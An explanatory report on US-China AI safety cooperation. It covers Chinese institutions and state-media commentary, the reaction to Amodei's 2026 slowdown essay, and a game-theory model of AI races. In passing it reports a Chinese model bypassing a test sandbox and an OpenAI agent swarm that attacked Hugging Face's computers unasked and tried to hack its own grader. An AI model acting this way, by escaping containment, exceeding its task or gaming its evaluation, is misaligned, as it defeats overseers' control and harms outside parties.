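# AI safety cooperation between the United States and China: political rivalry, Chinese state media and proposed mechanisms

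## What AI safety cooperation means, and who speaks for China and the United States

The United States and China build most of the world's strongest AI systems, and both governments treat AI as part of a wider contest over trade, military power and advanced chips. AI safety cooperation is anything the two countries do, jointly or through coordinated separate action, to keep these systems from causing serious harm while that contest continues.

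AI safety research is the work of measuring and preventing that harm. It covers misuse (such as using a model to break into a bank's computers), accidents, and loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot reliably stop or correct it. Much of the work is testing, in which researchers put a model in a sandbox, a sealed computing environment, and look for dangerous abilities or attempts to get out. In August 2026 Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, bypassed a sandbox at Britain's AI Security Institute, according to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. Other researchers work on ways to train models to behave as intended, monitor them in use, and understand what goes on inside them.

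Rivals might want to cooperate on AI safety because accidents or misuse involving a model from San Francisco or Shenzhen can do catastrophic harm anywhere, as the Carnegie Endowment (2026) argued before the Beijing summit in May. They might hold back because safety work can pass on capabilities or secrets. For example, anyone who learns from a test how a model could attack a power grid also learns something about attacking power grids.

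People use the word "cooperation" for at least four things, and they ask for very different amounts of trust.

- **Exchanging findings.** Scientists or institutes pass on results, for instance a newly discovered way in which models evade monitoring. Much of this already happens through open publication.
- **Testing models together.** Both sides run the same tests, or agree on a method and compare results. This is easiest with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. For a model that sits on a company's own servers, somebody has to grant access.
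- **Warning each other of incidents.** One government tells the other that, say, an AI agent has escaped and is attacking outside computers. Neither has to explain how its models work, but one of them has to admit a failure, quickly, to a rival.
- **Agreeing limits.** Each side promises not to build or deploy something. Each then gives up a possible advantage and needs some way to check that the other has done the same.

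In *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, a guide to the Chinese bureaucracy written after the May 2026 summit, Matt Sheehan doubts that the last kind of cooperation is near. He expects the most important measures to be domestic, and thinks it unlikely that either country will act because the other has promised to. He does see value in discussing new risks and sharing ways to test models for threats that cross borders. So an official may reject any limit on AI development and still want an incident line, without contradiction.

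Diplomats also classify talks by who takes part. Track 1 talks are between governments. Track 1.5 talks include both officials and private experts, with the officials often speaking in a personal capacity, and Track 2 talks include only private experts. Scientists in Track 2 talks can exchange findings and draft proposals, but they cannot commit a government to anything. Incident warnings between states and binding limits require Track 1 talks, which is the kind Washington and Beijing agreed to hold in September 2026.

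### One Chinese word for safety and security

English-speaking specialists usually separate safety, which concerns accidents and unforeseen behaviour, from security, which concerns attackers. Chinese uses one word for both, *anquan* (安全), so a translator into English has to choose between them.

A technical document on generative AI from TC260, China's national cybersecurity standards committee, is a good example. Its Chinese drafters gave it an English title about "security requirements". The translators at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) used the other word, in CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, and explained in a note that the drafters were mainly discussing accidents and unforeseen problems. The sentence on the document's scope can therefore come out in two ways:

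The document sets basic requirements for generative AI services, covering the safety (or security) of the corpus and the model, as well as safety (or security) measures.

A corpus is the text on which developers train a model. "Corpus safety" suggests keeping out material that would teach the model to produce harmful output, while "corpus security" suggests protecting the data from theft and sabotage. A company could discuss corpus safety fairly freely with foreign colleagues, but it would generally keep corpus security matters from them.

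Chinese regulators also use the word *anquan* for political control. According to CSET's introduction to the TC260 document, its 30-odd risks include familiar ones, such as algorithmic bias and leaks of personal data, and it also gives guidance on answering questions about China's political system and history. In China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025), Alex Colville examined the standards that followed in March 2025. They list 31 risks, with violations of "core socialist values" at the top, and require developers to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and update it monthly. One set of sample questions, partly written by a body that helped draft the standards, treats advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power. Colville concluded that Western researchers such as Sheehan, who saw Chinese and American views of AI safety converging, were overlooking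 how firmly China puts political security first.

Sheehan later concedes much of this. He writes that for most of the past five years the regulator concentrated on "content security", meaning control of what models output. Over roughly the last two years, he adds, the focus has widened to include psychological harm, AI-enabled cyberattacks, the risks of AI agents and loss of human control. Loss of control is covered in version 2.0 of the AI Safety and Governance Framework, which TC260 and a sister body published in 2025. The two accounts are more compatible than the dispute between Sheehan and Colville suggests, because Colville describes rules that a company must satisfy before it can launch a model, while much of the newer material on extreme risks is guidance or standards still in draft. A Chinese official who endorses "AI safety" may mean content control, extreme risks or both.

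### Who decides in China

The Communist Party has final authority. Sheehan explains that ministries and regulators write nearly all the rules on AI, but they answer to Party commissions and to members of the Politburo, the Party's top leadership body. The readout of one Politburo study session on AI called for technology monitoring, early risk warning and emergency response. The newsletter *AI Safety in China #20* counted this among the most specific mentions of safety mechanisms in any high-level Chinese document to that point. Xi Jinping, the Party's leader, told a conference in Shanghai in July 2026 that AI should "always remain under human control", according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026).

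AI companies deal most with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which writes and enforces most of the binding rules. Companies must file their models with it before a public launch. In 2023 Chinese firms delayed their chatbots for months while the CAC finished its rules on generative AI, according to CNA. The China Media Project places the CAC directly under the Party's Central Propaganda Department, whereas Sheehan describes it as the office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, a Party body that Xi once chaired and that his chief of staff, Cai Qi, now chairs. Past heads of the CAC have also been deputy heads of the Propaganda Department, which probably explains the difference. Under both descriptions, the CAC is a Party organ with direct access to the top leadership. Sheehan judges that it has little experience of discussing technical rules with foreign officials.

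TC260 works under the CAC and turns broad policy into technical standards. Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei's cloud business and Zhipu AI helped draft the document on generative AI. The committee has since set up a working group on AI *anquan*, and Sheehan expects it to become a main place where the Chinese state works out how to handle the risks of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their time.

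Three ministries matter for dealings with the United States:

- The **Ministry of Foreign Affairs** handles AI diplomacy. Its Department of Arms Control coordinates AI policy across the ministry, and the department's chief holds the title of coordinator for AI affairs.
- The **Ministry of Commerce** deals with export controls, so it has a hand in any bargain that touches trade in technology.
- The **Ministry of State Security**, the foreign intelligence service, takes part in testing for cyber vulnerabilities. Its minister, Chen Yixin, warned in September 2026 that American models such as Anthropic's Mythos could pose serious risks to China's critical infrastructure.

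The National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, seems to be responsible for coordinating these bodies. The leadership never announced the role, and Sheehan says he cannot tell how well the coordination works. He also finds that American negotiators face a recurring problem because powerful Chinese officials often have little experience or interest in talking to foreigners, and the officials best able to do so often lack power.

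### Who decides in the United States

On 4 October 2026 President Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a White House "Super Intelligence Force", which uses Trump's preferred term for AI. The group will coordinate the federal government's dealings with AI companies, infrastructure operators and the public, according to KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026). Its members also include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to Claire Carter's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (2026). Clayton has argued against a pause in development, saying that being first would leave the country better able to deal with the risks, particularly those from adversaries, in an interview cited in Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief to lead new White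 House AI task* (2026).

Quartz (2026), citing Reuters, reported in July that Treasury Secretary Bessent would lead the American delegation in the AI talks planned for September. He already handled economic talks with China, usually opposite Vice Premier He Lifeng, and his department had been helping the largest American banks patch weaknesses that new AI models might expose. The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* quoted him as saying in May that he did not think there would be discussions with China on AI if China were ahead.

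In the same interview Bessent said that the Commerce Department was responsible for approving sales of Nvidia's H200 chip. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers export controls, including licences for sending AI chips and chipmaking machines to China. But Commerce also houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025. CAISI tests advanced models and works with developers on a voluntary basis. It would be a natural partner for joint testing, but it has no exact counterpart in China. The China AI Safety and Development Association, which Chinese organisations formed as a first attempt at such an institute, has a different design and mandate, and Sheehan is unsure whether it has any power beyond that of its members.

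American AI companies decide a great deal. Congress has passed no law that broadly regulates AI development or use, and the accord that several AI companies signed at the White House in September 2026, which includes internal and external reviews, is voluntary. An American negotiator could promise to share a warning or withhold a chip, but a promise about what OpenAI or Anthropic will train next would depend largely on those companies. Chinese negotiators have more leverage over their own companies, at least when they release a model to the public.

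### How much weight a Chinese article carries

All the main Chinese news outlets answer to the Party or the state, some more directly than others. Foreign reports often quote Chinese newspapers as speaking for the Chinese government.

| Outlet | Owner or supervisor | Standing of its commentary |
|---|---|---|
| Xinhua | News agency of the State Council, China's cabinet | Carries official texts; its own comment is authoritative only when marked as authorised |
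| People's Daily | Newspaper of the Party's Central Committee, under the Propaganda Department | Its editorials and "commentator" articles speak for the leadership |
| Global Times | Commercial tabloid belonging to People's Daily | Speaks for itself |
| China Daily | English-language newspaper under the Propaganda Department | Presents the Party's case to foreigners, without People's Daily's rank |
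| Yuyuan Tantian | Social media account of the state broadcaster CCTV, launched in 2019 during the trade war | Freer in tone than CCTV, which can disown it if something proves wrong |

The U.S. State Department's *Designation of Additional Chinese Media Entities as Foreign Missions*, from June 2020, put this control into legal terms by classing the American operations of nine outlets as arms of a foreign government. The nine include Xinhua, People's Daily, Global Times, CCTV and China Daily's distributor. The designation establishes who controls the outlets, but not whether a particular article expresses a decision by the leadership.

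Analysts judge how much weight a Chinese official comment carries by its issuer's rank in the institutional hierarchy. The China Project's *Who speaks for the Chinese government?* (2017) describes this method as used by Alice Miller, a former CIA analyst of Chinese politics. A ministry statement commits the ministry. A spokesman's answer at a daily briefing ranks below a formal written statement, which ranks below a statement in the government's name.

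An unsigned editorial gives the newspaper's view, so its weight depends on which newspaper publishes it. An editorial in People's Daily gives the Central Committee's view, but Miller says nothing in Global Times is authoritative "in any meaningful sense". The Guardian once based a headline about Chinese state media and taking Taiwan by force on a Global Times editorial. When American AI executives called for slower development in September 2026, Global Times and the foreign ministry responded differently. Global Times accused Anthropic of following a "Cold War playbook", while the ministry's spokesman, in the remarks that CNA quoted, condemned "fearmongering" and called on all parties to develop AI openly.

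A signed column normally represents only its author's views, unless the author holds high office, as Chen Yixin does, or the byline is a pen name for an institution. People's Daily prints articles under such pen names, which pun on the institutions behind them. "Zhong Sheng", which sounds like "voice of China", marks comment on international affairs. A table in China Media Project's *The Repetition Complex* (2025) lists more than a dozen of these names, including one for the CAC. Specialists disagree about how authoritative the articles are. Michael Swaine, a scholar of Chinese foreign policy, first called the Zhong Sheng articles "quasi-authoritative" but later ranked them at the top of the non-authoritative category.

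Quoted experts have the least authority to speak for either government. Brian Tse, who runs the research group Concordia AI, told reporters that Chinese and American experts largely agree on AI risks. His statement is evidence of what experts think, but it doesn't commit any official to a position.

Low-ranking commentary can still be informative. The political scientist Jessica Chen Weiss reads early, unofficial pieces as a sign of domestic pressure that the government is choosing to allow, and as a guide to the limits of permitted debate. When papers that usually write their own commentary all start running the same Xinhua text, they are probably under orders. According to a leaked instruction, censors told Chinese outlets a week before Trump's first inauguration in 2017 to use only Xinhua's copy on relations with the United States, and banned unauthorised criticism of Trump. Such leaks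 are hard to authenticate.

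## The September 2026 call for a slowdown and China's response

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. In it, he asked AI companies to slow the rate at which they make their models more capable, and asked the US government to hold back China's AI industry so that America's lead would grow. Over the next four days, Chinese newspapers and China's foreign ministry replied mostly to the request to hold back China, while President Trump rejected the request for a slowdown.

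### What Amodei proposed

One of the two reasons Amodei gave for wanting to slow down now is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do a growing share of the work of building their successors. He thinks this has drastically sped up progress since about the summer of 2026 and could outpace people's ability to understand and control the systems.

The other is an incident from the same summer. A swarm of OpenAI's agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, attacked the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had asked them to. Some agents sacrificed themselves for the group, and the swarm tried to hack the program that was grading its performance. Nobody was harmed and the economic damage was minimal. Amodei wrote that he worries that within 6 to 12 months, a similar swarm with greater abilities might take over the entire internet with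 a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of damage. This is his personal judgement.

Calls for a pause go back to 2023, but Amodei thinks they made little sense then. Models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour, and he compares slowing down to study them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Researchers can now see deception, cheating and cyberattacks in models. He thinks an extra year or two to study these behaviours, before models reach critical levels of capability, could greatly reduce the risk. Training would continue, but companies would take longer to make each model safe, and outsiders would confirm that they had done so.

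His plan has three steps, which he says need not come strictly in order:

1. Every frontier company gives outside evaluators, such as the testing organisation METR, continuing access like that of an employee. The evaluators check whether the company keeps its safety promises, and they report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this step at once, without waiting for its rivals.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of these agreements would run into legal obstacles, so governments would have to help.
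3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments as far as possible, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

The third step has four levels, as Aditya Sinha, a public policy specialist, explains in The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*. The lowest is a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons and the highest is a full pause. A "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement falls between them, which Amodei models on SALT, the American-Soviet agreements that capped missile numbers. Sinha objects that a satellite can count missiles, whereas nobody outside a data centre can tell whether its chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. His objection is much weaker against the bioweapons ban, since testers can at least ask a released model for help with a weapon and see how it responds.

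### What he asked Washington to do about China

Amodei asked the United States to sell China no advanced AI chips, crack down on chip smuggling and stop unauthorised distillation (training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model), according to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*. In a letter of 27 July, he had also opposed sales of chipmaking equipment, according to a Portuguese-language report, *Anthropic propõe restrição à venda de chips à China* (2026). Even with these restrictions, Chinese companies could still rent American chips remotely from data centres in Southeast Asia, which NDTV describes as a harder gap to close.

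Amodei wrote that these measures would "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years" if companies and the government carried them out well. He expects AI to matter most to the balance of power in those years.

Amodei agrees with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that a Chinese lead in AI would be a grave danger to the United States and the world. Bauschard (2026) quotes the passage in *The Race to What?*, a critical essay on this part of the argument. Amodei says projects associated with the Communist Party would run alignment risks (the risk that a system pursues aims its developers never intended) that American companies are carefully preventing. Even if those projects avoided such accidents, he argues, they could put China in a position to dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. In the July letter he also warned that governments could subject their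 own citizens to extremely severe repression.

Amodei also links the chip controls to the slowdown, arguing that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead. If American companies were seven months ahead and slowed by ten months, a Chinese project could pass them. A wider lead therefore allows more time for safety work, and on this reasoning export controls are part of the safety plan.

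He expects the controls to work because of scaling laws, the regular relationship between a model's ability and the computing power used to train it. China can make few advanced chips itself, so he concludes that it cannot surpass American models without American chips. Distillation weakens this barrier, because training a model on another model's answers takes far less computing power than training one from scratch.

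Amodei added the slowdown to a China strategy that Anthropic already had. Earlier in 2026, the company had described two possible situations in 2028. In one, policymakers have tightened chip controls and disrupted distillation, and democracies have a commanding lead. In the other, they have not, and China competes close to the frontier. Anthropic preferred the first, partly because a commanding lead would avoid a destabilising neck-and-neck race. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November 2026, Amodei restated the third step as seeking coordination with China on AI safety "while also holding the line on export controls".

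### Four days of Chinese replies

Global Times responded first, in its "Cold War playbook" editorial on Sunday 13 September. As Reuters reported in The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026), the editorial said that the essay might look like a rational statement about safety, but that its true agenda was to curb China's development and keep China out of global AI governance. It also said that shutting China out of global AI innovation would put the world through more costly trial and error and increase the risk of losing control.

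On the same day, the paper's reporters interviewed three Chinese experts. The reporters' article also ran on the website of the parent newspaper, People's Daily, as *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026).

Xiang Ligang, a commentator on telecoms and technology policy, called Amodei's argument contradictory because Amodei admits that pacing AI worldwide requires cooperation with China but also wants to restrict China's access to chips, computing power and models. Xiao Qian, of Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance, pointed to Anthropic's business interests. According to Xiao, Chinese open-source models are improving quickly and challenge Anthropic on cost and performance, so keeping Chinese companies away from American technology protects Anthropic's competitive position.

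Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher in Shenzhen who once worked with Amodei, described a broader incentive. Once people believe that a technology will decide the fate of nations, he said, governments treat the company that makes it as strategic infrastructure. The company then gains policy influence and a higher valuation, and newcomers find it harder to enter the industry. Liu still said that people should take long-term risks seriously.

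China Daily followed on Monday 14 September, after Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI had backed the essay, and called this a "coordinated play". Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development* quotes the three aims China Daily saw behind the move: to blunt China's advance, to win favourable policy in Washington and to keep investors excited about American AI. China Daily compared the three companies to a club that writes its membership rules before announcing the guest list.

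Yet China Daily ended by saying that the two countries should work together "where neither can manage the consequences alone", and that the talks already planned were an opportunity to do so. The Straits Times' *Chinese state media dismisses ‘self-serving’ AI slowdown call* reported this passage alongside the accusations.

Guo Jiakun, the foreign ministry's spokesman, made his remarks about fearmongering on 14 September. They are the only remarks in this exchange that represent a ministry's position. He said that fearmongering, confrontation and "vicious competition" would disrupt global governance and serve nobody. In the remarks the newspapers quoted, he neither accepted nor ruled out slower development. The same day, a Chinese standards body released an updated safety framework that warns of recursive self-improvement, one of Amodei's two reasons for slowing down.

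Global Times returned to the subject on Wednesday 16 September, after American politicians had rejected a slowdown. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) quoted several Chinese experts who thought this rejection was compatible with the theory of a coordinated American plan. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, said that officials and companies both want to preserve American dominance, the officials by going faster and the companies by making rivals go slower. He predicted that no company would slow down, since each wants only the others to. Li Yong, of the China Association of International Trade, considered the call for a slowdown a face-saving excuse by companies whose huge investments had not given them an overwhelming edge.

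Anger at Anthropic extended beyond state media. On 13 September Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, published a blog post that spread widely, according to ChinaTalk's *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*. He wrote that the most advanced AI should be open and cheap for everyone, and that Anthropic's control of it would be as grave as Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies. He also wrote that he expects the systems he works on to make his own skills obsolete. He felt he had no choice but to join the race, because other companies' models would make his skills obsolete even if he stopped. Several prominent Chinese outlets, one of them state-owned, covered the post sympathetically. Liu was speaking for himself, and DeepSeek neither endorsed the post nor asked him to take it down.

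### Washington also says no

The leaders of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind endorsed Amodei's essay within 48 hours. Sinha says that none of them named a rate of progress, so the endorsements required nothing of them.

Trump dismissed the idea on 14 September according to Reuters, or on the 13th according to Exame's *A 'guerra fria da IA'* (2026). He blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerated concerns and said he wanted to keep America's lead over China, "because whoever wins AI wins". On 15 September, US House Speaker Mike Johnson said the country would lose its competitive edge over China under a moratorium, and that AI companies could regulate themselves. Amodei had not proposed a moratorium, and had written that pacing does not mean halting training. Bessent wanted AI labs to answer for what they create, but thought it important to stay ahead of China.

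David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI, objected that the leading companies need nobody's permission to slow down and are already legally liable when their systems misbehave. Sinha replies that customers' choices don't protect outsiders like those the OpenAI swarm attacked, and that liability applies only after the damage is done. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya accused Amodei of trying to stop open source and concentrate power in Anthropic, which is similar to what Xiao told Global Times. Some members of Congress instead urged new rules after two Anthropic researchers warned of human extinction.

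The Global Times argues that both American camps want to contain China, and it is right that they share a goal. Trump and Amodei both say that the United States must stay ahead. But they disagree about the means, including those that hurt China most. Trump has kept controls on the most advanced chips and on chipmaking equipment, yet he has been open to selling China Nvidia's H200 chip, which Beijing has avoided buying so that it can build up its own industry. According to NDTV, his administration has also held back from tougher action on smuggling in Southeast Asia and from sanctions on Chinese companies that distil American models. One reason is that China could respond by restricting exports of rare earths, metals that American weapons makers need. If Washington were following a single containment plan, it would be unlikely to offer China chips that Amodei wants to withhold.

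### Does a selfish motive make the danger unreal?

The Chinese writers accused Amodei of wanting to hold China back and of using talk of danger as a cover.

He says openly in the essay that he wants to hold China back. China Daily's image of a club without China also fits his second step, in which only companies from democratic countries coordinate. It fits the third step poorly, because that step is to seek an agreement with governments such as China's.

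There is also evidence of a commercial motive. Anthropic is preparing a stock market listing that Sinha expects to exceed $2 trillion, and cheaper Chinese models threaten its sales. However, Anthropic took on embedded evaluators before any rival had to. Sinha adds that the Pentagon blacklisted the company in March 2026, and that companies do not usually capture a regulator that is punishing them. These facts are consistent with mixed motives, which most executives probably have.

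Anthropic may gain from warnings about AI, but the danger could still be real. Evidence from people who gain nothing if Anthropic prospers would help settle the question. METR investigated the OpenAI swarm, but Sacks points out that it shares investors and staff with Anthropic, so a determined sceptic could discount its findings. China's own standards body is harder to discount. Its drafters, working under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, wrote that AI was showing a tendency towards recursive self-improvement and that people should watch whether its speed and direction might exceed human control. Kimi K3, the model that bypassed a British test sandbox in August, also came from a Chinese company. This evidence supports Amodei's claim that the problem is real, but not his estimate that a swarm could seize the internet within a year, for which readers have mainly his word.

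Xiang's charge of contradiction is partly right, but governments can restrict a rival and negotiate with it in the same period, as the United States and the Soviet Union did when they agreed on SALT. It is harder to say what China would gain from a deal. An agreement that limits everyone's pace also tends to fix everyone's rank, and Sinha makes a similar complaint about rules that require a certificate for each level of capability. If China is seven months behind when it signs, it might expect to stay seven months behind for as long as the agreement lasts, or to fall further behind if the export controls slow it down. The deal would be worthwhile for Beijing only if it cared more about lowering the chance of catastrophe than about catching up.

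There is little evidence yet to test Ma's prediction that no company will slow down. By November Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, and Amodei had outlined legislation that includes speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement and would bind Anthropic as well as its competitors. But evaluators do not slow development by themselves, and Amodei still describes stopping or pausing as infeasible and undesirable.

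### How far behind Chinese models are

If America can slow down only by the length of its lead, it needs to know how long that lead is. Qi cites Stanford University's AI Index for 2026, which puts the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7 per cent, with the two countries trading places on various tests since early 2025. The American lead is clearer when measured in time. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, finds that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average, according to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts the lag at six and a half months, across dozens of tests.

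These numbers can all be correct because they measure different things. The percentage compares two scores at one moment. The lag is the time Chinese models take to reach a level that American models reached earlier. If the best score on some scale rises by 5 per cent a year, a gap of 2.7 per cent equals about six and a half months of progress. The lag is more useful for deciding how long a country could safely wait. The same lag also matters more when progress speeds up, because a seven-month-old model is then further behind the newest one.

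Epoch's method probably understates the US lead. It dates models by their public release, but Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their strongest models internal for months, while Chinese labs tend to release theirs quickly. ChinaTalk's writer personally estimates that this adds two months to the lead.

An average over many tests also hides differences between tasks, since a Chinese model may be close behind in coding but further behind in other work. Price and access matter too. Qi quotes JPMorgan analysts, who said that Kimi K3 and another Chinese open-weight model, GLM-5.3, came close to the American frontier this summer while being free to download and much cheaper to run. The same analysts said that the United States still leads in capability, which fits poorly with the article's account of China closing the gap.

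Bauschard goes further and doubts that a general lead in models adds much to national power. A country needs minerals, factories, energy and engineers to turn a better model into better drones, and China might have the stronger robotics industry even while America has the stronger model. He wants people who warn of a Chinese lead to name the specific ability they fear, say how long one side would have it, and explain why the other could not defend itself. Amodei names a danger in his passage on drones but leaves out most of these details.

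The lag depends on American progress, too. ChinaTalk calls this "drafting", after cyclists who ride behind a leader to save energy. Chinese labs distil American models, buy training material more cheaply once it is a few months old, and use methods that American labs have already proved. The leading American labs have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese labs. Based on the past relationship between computing power and capability, the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that this advantage should give them a lead of about 13 months, and that distillation shortens that lead by about six and a half months. The distillation estimate is based on little data, and ChinaTalk suspects that drafting as a whole shortens the lead by somewhat more.

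If these estimates are roughly right, Amodei's rule is too strict for the present situation. When American companies slow down, Chinese companies have fewer new models to learn from, so they also slow down somewhat. In ChinaTalk's example, American labs hold back each new model for an extra six months and Chinese labs lose about six months of new material to learn from, which leaves the gap roughly unchanged. Limits on computing or automated research would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it. Chinese labs might lose less if they find more efficient methods, though ChinaTalk doubts that labs with little computing power will out-invent labs with a lot.

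Amodei's own measures would change this. If the United States completely stopped Chinese labs from drafting, its lead would grow to perhaps 13 or 14 months. But Chinese labs would then be advancing by their own efforts, so an American slowdown would no longer hold them back, and each month of delay would shorten the lead by a full month. His rule fits the situation after the restrictions have succeeded better than it fits the situation in September 2026.

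### A model of the race

Amodei says that a larger lead leaves more room for safety, while his Chinese critics say that containment destroys the trust on which safety depends. Both claims appear in a simple mathematical model of teams racing to develop a powerful AI, which Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman built in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013).

Each team has a capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, which is the probability that its AI does not cause a disaster. Precautions slow a team down, so its speed is its capability minus its safety level, and the fastest team wins. A team gets 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 minus "enmity", which also runs from 0 to 1. A team with enmity 0 is just as happy for its rival to win, while one with enmity 1 considers the rival's victory as bad as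 a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams and each knows the other's capability. The leader has a lead *L* and chooses safety *s*. To overtake, the follower must cut its own safety to just below *s* − *L*, and that is also about what it can expect to gain from winning. If it stays behind, it can expect *s* × (1 − *e*), where *e* is enmity. Overtaking pays whenever

*s* − *L* > *s* × (1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > *L*/*e*.

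The leader can therefore be as safe as *L*/*e*, up to 1, before the follower would do better by cutting corners and passing it. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety level can be as high as 0.4. If the leader chose 0.6, the follower could win with a safety level of almost 0.4, which is better than the 0.3 it would expect from staying behind.

| Situation | Lead | Enmity | Leader's safety level |
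|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Lead doubles | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Enmity halves | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.8 |
| Lead and enmity both double | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Enmity doubles, lead unchanged | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 |

Widening the lead and reducing enmity are equally good ways to make the leader safer. Export controls help if they increase the lead by a larger proportion than they increase enmity. If they double both, nobody is any safer, and if they double enmity without slowing China, the chance of a safe outcome falls by half.

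In this calculation, Beijing's fear of an American victory matters because China, as the follower, decides whether to try to overtake the United States. A credible promise that the United States would not use its lead to dominate China would discourage such an attempt, just as a bigger lead would. By the same logic, an essay that presents the lead as a matter of who dominates whom gives Beijing more reason to try to overtake, even if every chip control in the essay succeeds.

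Amodei's rule is also a special case of the formula. When enmity is 1, the formula reduces to *s* = *L*, so the most safety the leader can adopt equals its lead. Amodei is in effect assuming that China would rather risk catastrophe than lose to the United States.

Some of the rhetoric of September 2026 fits that assumption. Bessent said of a Chinese lead that "nothing else would matter", and Liu Shengyu's comparison with Hitler expresses a similar dread on the Chinese side. If enmity is that high, the model supports Amodei's position. Enmity cannot rise above 1, so once it is over 0.5 it cannot double, and a policy that doubles the lead must leave the leader safer. ChinaTalk's estimates suggest that ending all drafting would roughly double the lead. Amodei's Chinese critics have the better case if relations are still fairly good, because the two countries then have a lot of trust left to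 lose. They also have a case if the controls achieve little. China has so far narrowed the gap despite the restrictions, although nobody knows how small it would be without them.

A lead in the model can be roughly converted into months by supposing that full precautions would delay the leader by two years, the upper end of the extra time that Amodei hopes for. A lead of seven months is then about 0.3, and a lead of 14 months about 0.6. At enmity 1, the safety level equals the lead, so even the 14-month lead would leave a 40 per cent chance of disaster. That percentage is not a forecast, but it suggests that a lead alone may not provide enough time, even if all of Amodei's assumptions about China are correct.

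Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that risk can rise as teams learn more about each other's capabilities, because a team that sees a rival close behind has a reason to cut its precautions. Publishing the exact size of the gap between the United States and China could therefore increase the risk. Sacks has already cited the gap as a reason to race, saying that with America only six to nine months ahead, "every month counts".

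The model leaves out much of what the two governments are arguing about. The lead is fixed in advance, so the follower cannot benefit from the leader's progress, and a slowdown by the leader does not slow the follower. The model has one race with one winner, but companies release new AI models every few months, and a lagging lab can cause a disaster without winning. The teams cannot sign an agreement or check each other's compliance, and the follower cannot use force. Bauschard cites a 2025 report by FP Analytics which argued that, if Beijing thought American companies were close to human-level AI, it might move against Taiwan or try to disrupt the American effort before the advantage became permanent. If so, a bigger lead could bring on a conflict, a risk the formula does not include.

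The two-team version of the model also leaves out other countries. In the model, adding teams can increase the danger. Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, worries that countries outside the contest will have less say over its rules, and Sinha adds that every measure for slowing China also slows a country in third place, such as India.

Perhaps the model's most serious omission is disagreement about the danger, since both teams know exactly how likely a disaster is. Sinha describes a newer model, from the Belgian university KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, in which the harm from losing control can exceed the benefit of winning. In one of its four outcomes, called Subversion, the leader pauses and the follower races to overtake it. Sinha thinks that Amodei's essay assumes this situation and tries to address it by cutting off the follower's chips. By his count,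 the essay has three paragraphs on chips and one sentence on sharing incident data with Beijing. But according to his account of the preprint, Subversion ends when the follower comes to see catastrophe as more harmful, not when its chip supply shrinks. Evidence about accidents that Chinese officials find convincing would then help more than another round of export controls.

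## How Chinese state media have framed AI safety since 2023

Researchers who study the press use the word "frame" for a recurring way of presenting an issue, one that points to a particular problem and often to a culprit and a remedy too. Chinese state media have returned to four frames when they write about AI safety:

- Containment: Americans talk about AI safety in order to hold China back.
- Openness: AI is safer when anyone can inspect and use it, so closed American models are part of the problem.
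- American danger: the threat comes from American chips, American models or the people who use them against China.
- Shared risk: AI can harm every country, so countries have to deal with it together.

A single article often uses two or three of these.

### From the 2023 initiative to the H20 chip

China issued its Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023 at the third Belt and Road Forum, a meeting in Beijing for countries in China's overseas infrastructure programme (Liu and Xu, 2025, *推进全球人工智能安全治理的中国方案及战略实践*). The CAC, China's internet regulator, posted the text on its WeChat account, 网信中国, as *全球人工智能治理倡议* (2023). *全球人工智能治理倡议* says that AI brings risks that are hard to foresee, that governing it concerns the fate of all humanity, and that states should exchange information and cooperate on the technology to prevent harm.

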